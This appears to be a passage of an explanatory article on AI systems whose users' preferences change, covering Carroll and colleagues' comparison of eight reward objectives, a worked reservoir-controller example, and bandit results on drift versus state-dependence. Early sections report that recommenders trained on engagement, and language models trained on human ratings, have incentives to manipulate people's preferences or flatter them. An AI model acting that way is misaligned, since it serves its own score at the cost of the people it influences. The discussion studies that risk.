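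A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too high for those optimized only for engagement. For a long-run recommender trained on simulated choices from the model, the estimated combined score was 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on such estimates could tell which of two recommenders was worse but still underestimate the damage.

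Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from manipulation, and they acknowledge that this won't be true of every real setting. Their method also needs a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The simulations therefore show how the incentive works, but they don't measure how often it leads to manipulation by real recommenders.

The 2024 paper cites later evidence from research on clickbait and a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Both are consistent with systems learning to influence the people who rate them, but neither requires those people's preferences to change. A flattering answer can get a higher rating, and a misleading headline can get a click, from someone whose preferences are the same as before.

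### Eight objectives compared

A system designed from the start to allow for changing preferences needs a rule for which preferences to use when scoring each step. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Can reward changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
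| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock preferences in, or make the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the system doesn't alter how preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
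| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward creates the strongest incentive to influence people. It favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even over a single step, because by the end of that step he approves of what happened, whereas real-time reward favours converting him only over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training language models on human ratings similar to final reward, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

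Privileged reward avoids this if the choice is good. Son and colleagues place their method partly in this category because they treat present preferences as the most important. They also note that it resembles initial reward, since people will keep using the finished model after their preferences change again.

ParetoUD tries to avoid choosing between the sets of preferences. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as the system doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it accepts any that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

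In the reservoir example, suppose a could be 2 or 4, and doing nothing means releasing no water. If the turbines generate 1.5 units of electricity per unit of water, the designer with a = 4 objects to any release, so ParetoUD accepts only inaction. If they generate 2.5, the designer with a = 2 would release 8 units and the designer with a = 4 would release 1.6. Both would rather release any amount up to about 3.3 units than none. Below 1.6 units, both would gain from releasing more, so ParetoUD accepts anything from 1.6 to about 3.3 units. It gives no reason to choose any particular amount in that range.

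For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. But inaction may not be neutral, since a dam whose gates stay shut will eventually overflow. "Doing nothing" could mean leaving the gates as they are or returning to the operators' old schedule, and these baselines would permit different releases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison requires an inactive policy.

They use small invented examples, which prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. They argue that a designer must still choose between a cautious system that may do very little and one that relies on someone's judgement about which influence is acceptable.

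### When to accept a change

People revise their preferences for good reasons. A designer who has seen a town run short of water may understand the stakes better than before, and a controller that kept the old coefficient would follow the designer's less experienced judgement over the current one. Refusing to update can also be paternalistic, because the person living with the system may have the best claim to decide what it does. Harland and colleagues add that nobody can predict a user's preferences perfectly, so some later correction will always be necessary.

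The argument against updating the objective immediately is that a new answer may come from fatigue, pressure or manipulation. A tired official might agree to a trade-off just to end the meeting, and one whose budget depends on electricity sales might understate the value they place on water. If the system caused the shift, accepting the new preference rewards the system for its influence. Holding Alice to her advance refusal of unhealthy food protects her from a passing craving, but it could also bind her to a view she has reconsidered and abandoned.

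One ideal, which Carroll and colleagues trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find this out in practice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* favours adapting to individuals within fixed safety limits. This prevents some of the worst outcomes but doesn't settle how to respond when preferences change within those limits.

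An engineer can still gather evidence about how a change came about. Fatigue is a less likely explanation if the designer gives the same new rate after a week's rest, can explain it, and stands by it after seeing how the reservoir would run. Pressure is harder to detect because it may persist through the week, so someone without a stake in electricity sales should ask the question. The engineer can check for the controller's influence by comparing the designer's answers with those of colleagues who never read its briefings. If the designer is a council, a recorded vote may be better evidence of its preferences than a message from its chair.

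These checks take time, and the controller has to act in the meantime. If a may be 4 and the turbines generate 1.5 units of electricity per unit of water, the controller could hold the water back, because it can release stored water later but can't recover released water. The town loses some electricity if the designer's new answer was a lapse. If a may instead have fallen from 4 to 2, holding water back is again easier to reverse, so the engineer has more reason to wait before accepting a change that permits larger releases than before accepting one that forbids them. During a flood the opposite is true, because a delay in opening the gates could do damage that no later release would repair.

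## What goes wrong when the remedies are swapped

An engineer can mistakenly update the designer's preferences when only the reservoir has changed, or fit a fixed curve when the preferences have changed. Either repair can match the designer's latest answer exactly, so the mistake doesn't show until the water level changes again.

### Treating state-dependence as drift

Suppose the controller again starts with 20 units of electricity and 50 of water, and can get 1.5 units of electricity for each unit of water it releases. The designer's coefficient a stays at 2. The designer's exchange rate is 1, so the engineer gives both objectives a weight of 1 and plans to refit the weights later if preferences change.

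| Water released | Electricity | Water left | Designer's exchange rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 1 | 10.37 |
| 4.4 | 26.7 | 45.6 | 1.5 | 10.43 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 | 2.3 | 10.36 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 9.90 |
| 30 | 65 | 20 | 13 | 8.78 |

With equal weights, the controller keeps releasing water past about 4.4 units, where the designer would stop. Beyond about 9.3 units, the designer is worse off than if the controller had released nothing. After 30 units, the designer is only as well off as they would be if the reservoir were still at 50 but there were about 4 units of electricity instead of 20.

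If the engineer asks for the exchange rate at that point, the designer answers 13. The engineer changes the weights to 1 and 13, and the log now shows a thirteenfold rise in the importance of water. But the designer's preferences have not drifted. Putting 13 into the formula for the coefficient gives a = 13 × 10/65 = 2, the same as at the start.

The refit also comes too late. The new weights stop further releases, but the reservoir needs 25.6 units of rain to return to the level the designer wanted. Asking the designer more often would have prevented most of the loss. After 5 units have been released, the designer's rate is about 1.57, so an engineer who refitted then would have stopped the controller with a utility of 10.42, almost the best possible. How often the engineer needs to ask depends on the reservoir's level. At a level of 20, releasing another 5 units would raise the rate from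 13 to 29.

Even constant refitting doesn't let the controller plan ahead. Suppose farms will draw another 20 units from the full reservoir before the end of the year. A controller whose weights always match the designer's present rate releases 4.4 units now, and the year ends with 26.7 units of electricity, 25.6 of water and a utility of 8.77. A controller with the whole curve calculates that the level will fall to 30, where the designer's rate is 2, so it releases nothing and the year ends with a utility of 8.99.

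An engineer who believes preferences are drifting will also give old answers less weight. With the discount of 0.95 per step that Son and colleagues used in several tests, 100 steps with the same number of answers at each step carry about as much weight as 20 undiscounted steps. If the reservoir was full in the early steps and low in the recent ones, the engineer loses most of the evidence about full reservoirs, which the controller will need again after the next rains. Son and colleagues found that discounting did no harm when preferences were fixed, but in that test they assigned the comparisons to dates at random. The old comparisons therefore covered the same kinds of situation as the new ones, which would not be true for a reservoir that had been falling for months.

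When the reservoir refills to 50 and electricity is back at 20, weights of 1 and 13 make the controller refuse to give up a unit of water for 12 units of electricity, although the designer would accept anything above 1. The next refit will look like drift in the opposite direction. In some fields, such false alarms would be expensive. Hayes and colleagues point out that when a government changes its plans for buying military equipment, it may have to pay to wind down one production line and start another, retrain personnel and manage with unbalanced forces in the meantime.

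### Treating drift as state-dependence

Now suppose that a rises from 2 to 4 while the water level falls from 50 to 45, with electricity at 20. The designer's exchange rate goes from 1 to 4 × 20/35, or about 2.29. The engineer assumes that the preferences are fixed and looks for a curve of the form ln e + k ln(w − c) that fits both answers. The two conditions are

20k/(50 − c) = 1 and 20k/(45 − c) = 2.29.

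They give k ≈ 0.44 and c ≈ 41.1. The table compares the exchange rates from this curve with the designer's actual rates now that a is 4.

| Water level | Rate from the fitted curve | Designer's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 1.6 |

The curve is right only at 45, the level at which the engineer last asked. Above that level, it sets the value of water too low. At 60, with 1.5 units of electricity on offer per unit of water, the controller releases about 9 units when the designer wants none released. To the designer, this is as bad as keeping the reservoir at 60 and losing nearly 5 of the 20 units of electricity. Even the original curve, with a = 2, gives a rate of 0.8 at 60, which is closer to the designer's.

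The engineer has treated a change in the designer's preferences as a limit that doesn't exist, which makes the controller too cautious below 45. At 42, it won't give up a unit of water for 3 units of electricity, a trade the designer would accept. It also treats 41.1 as the level at which the town's supply fails, although 31 usable units remain.

The mistake does not show in the fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two answers. Measuring the height of the intake pipe would have exposed it. With the limit held at 10, the answer at 50 requires a = 2 and the answer at 45 requires a = 4, so no single value of a fits both.

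An engineer who thinks the curve is finished also has little reason to ask about the designer's preferences again. If those preferences keep changing, the controller will keep optimizing for earlier ones, and its own performance measure won't reveal the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that scores every step by a person's initial preferences can do arbitrarily badly when each step is judged by the preferences the person has at that step.

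Son and colleagues measured the effect of serving outdated preferences, using simulated data about helpfulness and safety. A reward model that favoured helpful responses labelled the early comparisons, and one that favoured safe responses gradually replaced it. The two can disagree about how to answer a request such as how to rob a store. A language model trained as if all the comparisons expressed one fixed preference was over 10% less accurate at predicting the latest labels than one trained with older comparisons discounted. The experiment tested what happens when drift is ignored, but not what happens when it is mistaken for the effect of a changing state.

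### Evidence from related experiments

No published experiment appears to have directly tested either swap by giving an AI system the wrong remedy for a designer's shifting trade-offs and measuring the loss. The closest evidence comes from robots that learn from comparisons and from a simplified learning task called a bandit problem.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but has to keep its distance from a hot one. The user puts safety ahead of efficiency in both cases, but many methods would treat the hot stove as a new task and learn its reward function from scratch. An engineer who believes that preferences have drifted does much the same thing by starting again with new weights.

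In their method, the user first judges in which of two situations the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from the stove. The method learns from these answers how heat, weight or sharpness changes the importance of that feature. It then learns the user's trade-offs between features from ordinary comparisons. In three simulated table-top tasks, it reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many of these comparisons. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate.

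These figures show the value of modelling the context explicitly, but they overstate the harm a wrong diagnosis would do. The alternative methods also received the full state and could learn the effect of the stove, so they didn't mistake it for drift. When only one feature depended on context, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told their own method which one and used all 100 preliminary questions on it. Their method's advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

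In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, distinguish two reasons for rewards to fall. A listener may tire of a genre because a recommender keeps playing it, whereas a news story loses its appeal with time whether or not anyone recommends it. Boredom resembles the reservoir example, in which the controller's own releases make further releases less attractive, and the ageing of news resembles preference drift. The match is loose because rain and drought also change a reservoir's state without any action by the controller.

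In *Rotting Bandits* (2017), Levine, Crammer and Mannor studied options whose rewards fall each time the agent chooses them. According to Seznec and colleagues, the paper showed that leading algorithms for rewards that change with time perform poorly on this problem. Such algorithms often forget old rewards or retry options at random in case they have improved. When only the agent's choices reduce the rewards, a worn-out option never recovers, so each retry is wasted. Seznec and colleagues conclude that forgetting and random retries lead to linear regret, meaning that the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero however long the agent learns. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) gives a similar warning for options whose rewards rise each time the agent chooses them.

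Not every method built for change over time failed. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, Seznec and colleagues tested a method that discards an option's history only after detecting a significant change. With random retries switched off, it did very well when the fall in reward was moderate, but it missed smaller falls.

Their own algorithm works for either cause, and the user doesn't have to specify which one applies. For each option, it averages the latest reward, the latest two, the latest three and so on, adds a margin for uncertainty to each average, and takes the lowest result as its estimate. The proof requires that rewards never rise. An engineer can't rely on that condition, because reservoirs refill and designers can come to care more or less about water.

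Bandit theory also gives bounds on the losses from ignoring change and from guarding against it. Over T rounds, an agent can keep its total loss to the order of log T when rewards are fixed. But *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that any such agent can lose at least on the order of T/log T when rewards change abruptly, because it rarely retries options it has judged inferior and can take a long time to notice that one has improved. Conversely, Seznec and colleagues show that an agent with the best possible worst-case guarantee against abrupt changes must lose at least on the order of √T even when nothing changes. Asking the designer questions involves a similar trade-off, since it takes up time when the designer's preferences are fixed but is the only way to discover that they have changed.

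### When the state and the preferences both change

Suppose the water level falls from 50 to 30 while a rises from 2 to 4. With electricity at 20, the designer's exchange rate goes from 1 to 4. An engineer could attribute the increase entirely to drift, entirely to the water level, or partly to each. All three explanations fit the latest answer but give different rates once the reservoir refills.

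| Explanation | Repair | Rate at 30 | Rate at 50 | Rate at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only preferences changed | New fixed weights | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the level changed | Curve with k ≈ 1.33 and a limit of about 23.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both changed | Original curve with a = 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |

The fixed weights make the controller hold back too much water when the reservoir is full, while the curve fitted to both answers makes it release too much. That curve also puts the limit 13 units too high.

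A learning agent can't always solve a mixed problem by itself. Seznec and colleagues prove that if one option's reward may fall with use and another's with time, every learning method loses at least about T/8 over T rounds in some case when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1,250. The agent may do best to take the reward that is about to disappear and save the other for later, but that depends on how far each will fall, which the agent can't know in advance. The engineer is in a better position, because a gauge shows the water level and the designer can answer questions about levels that haven't occurred yet.

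### An order of work

The order of the engineer's investigation matters because refitting the weights removes the mismatch that could have revealed its own cause. Once the weights match a rate of 4, the controller's current settings don't show that the level accounts for half of the increase.

1. **Record the state.** The engineer stores each answer with its date, the water level, the electricity supplied and the height of the intake pipe. Knox and colleagues recommend checking a reward function for missing attributes, and the same check applies to this record.
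2. **Fit a curve.** The engineer fits it to answers given close together in time but about different levels, so that drift has little chance to affect it. Measured quantities, such as the level at which the town's supply fails, should stay fixed during the fit.
3. **Test the curve.** The engineer compares its predictions with new answers, and repeats old questions when the reservoir returns to an earlier level.
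4. **Update the part that failed.** The engineer changes the utility function only if the recorded state can't explain the mismatch.

In the mixed example, the original curve predicts a rate of 2 at a level of 30, but the designer answers 4. Asking the designer about a second level on the same day can show why. If the answer at 50 is 2, the coefficient has doubled. If it is about 1.33, the supply now fails at 20 instead of 10.

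If the coefficient has doubled, the old answers are still useful, because the engineer can double each recorded rate and keep the evidence about how the rate varies with the level. Discounting the old answers would throw that evidence away.

It also helps to record electricity and water separately, not just as a combined score. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it knocked over a vase when it could have swerved. With a single score, the robot can report only that swerving was worth 3.451 less. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight.

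The engineer should not simply adjust the utility function until the controller's behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues warn that acceptable behaviour can still be far from the best available. They cite two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first, in 2012, obtained acceptable results with one scalar reward, but the second, a year later, found better policies by trying several utility functions.

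When the water is falling quickly, the engineer may have to act before finishing the tests. Refitting the weights after every few units of water is a reasonable stopgap, since it would have stopped the first controller after 5 units instead of 30. The engineer should mark those weights as temporary and keep the earlier answers, so that anyone reading the log later doesn't mistake the stopgap for a change in what the designer wants.
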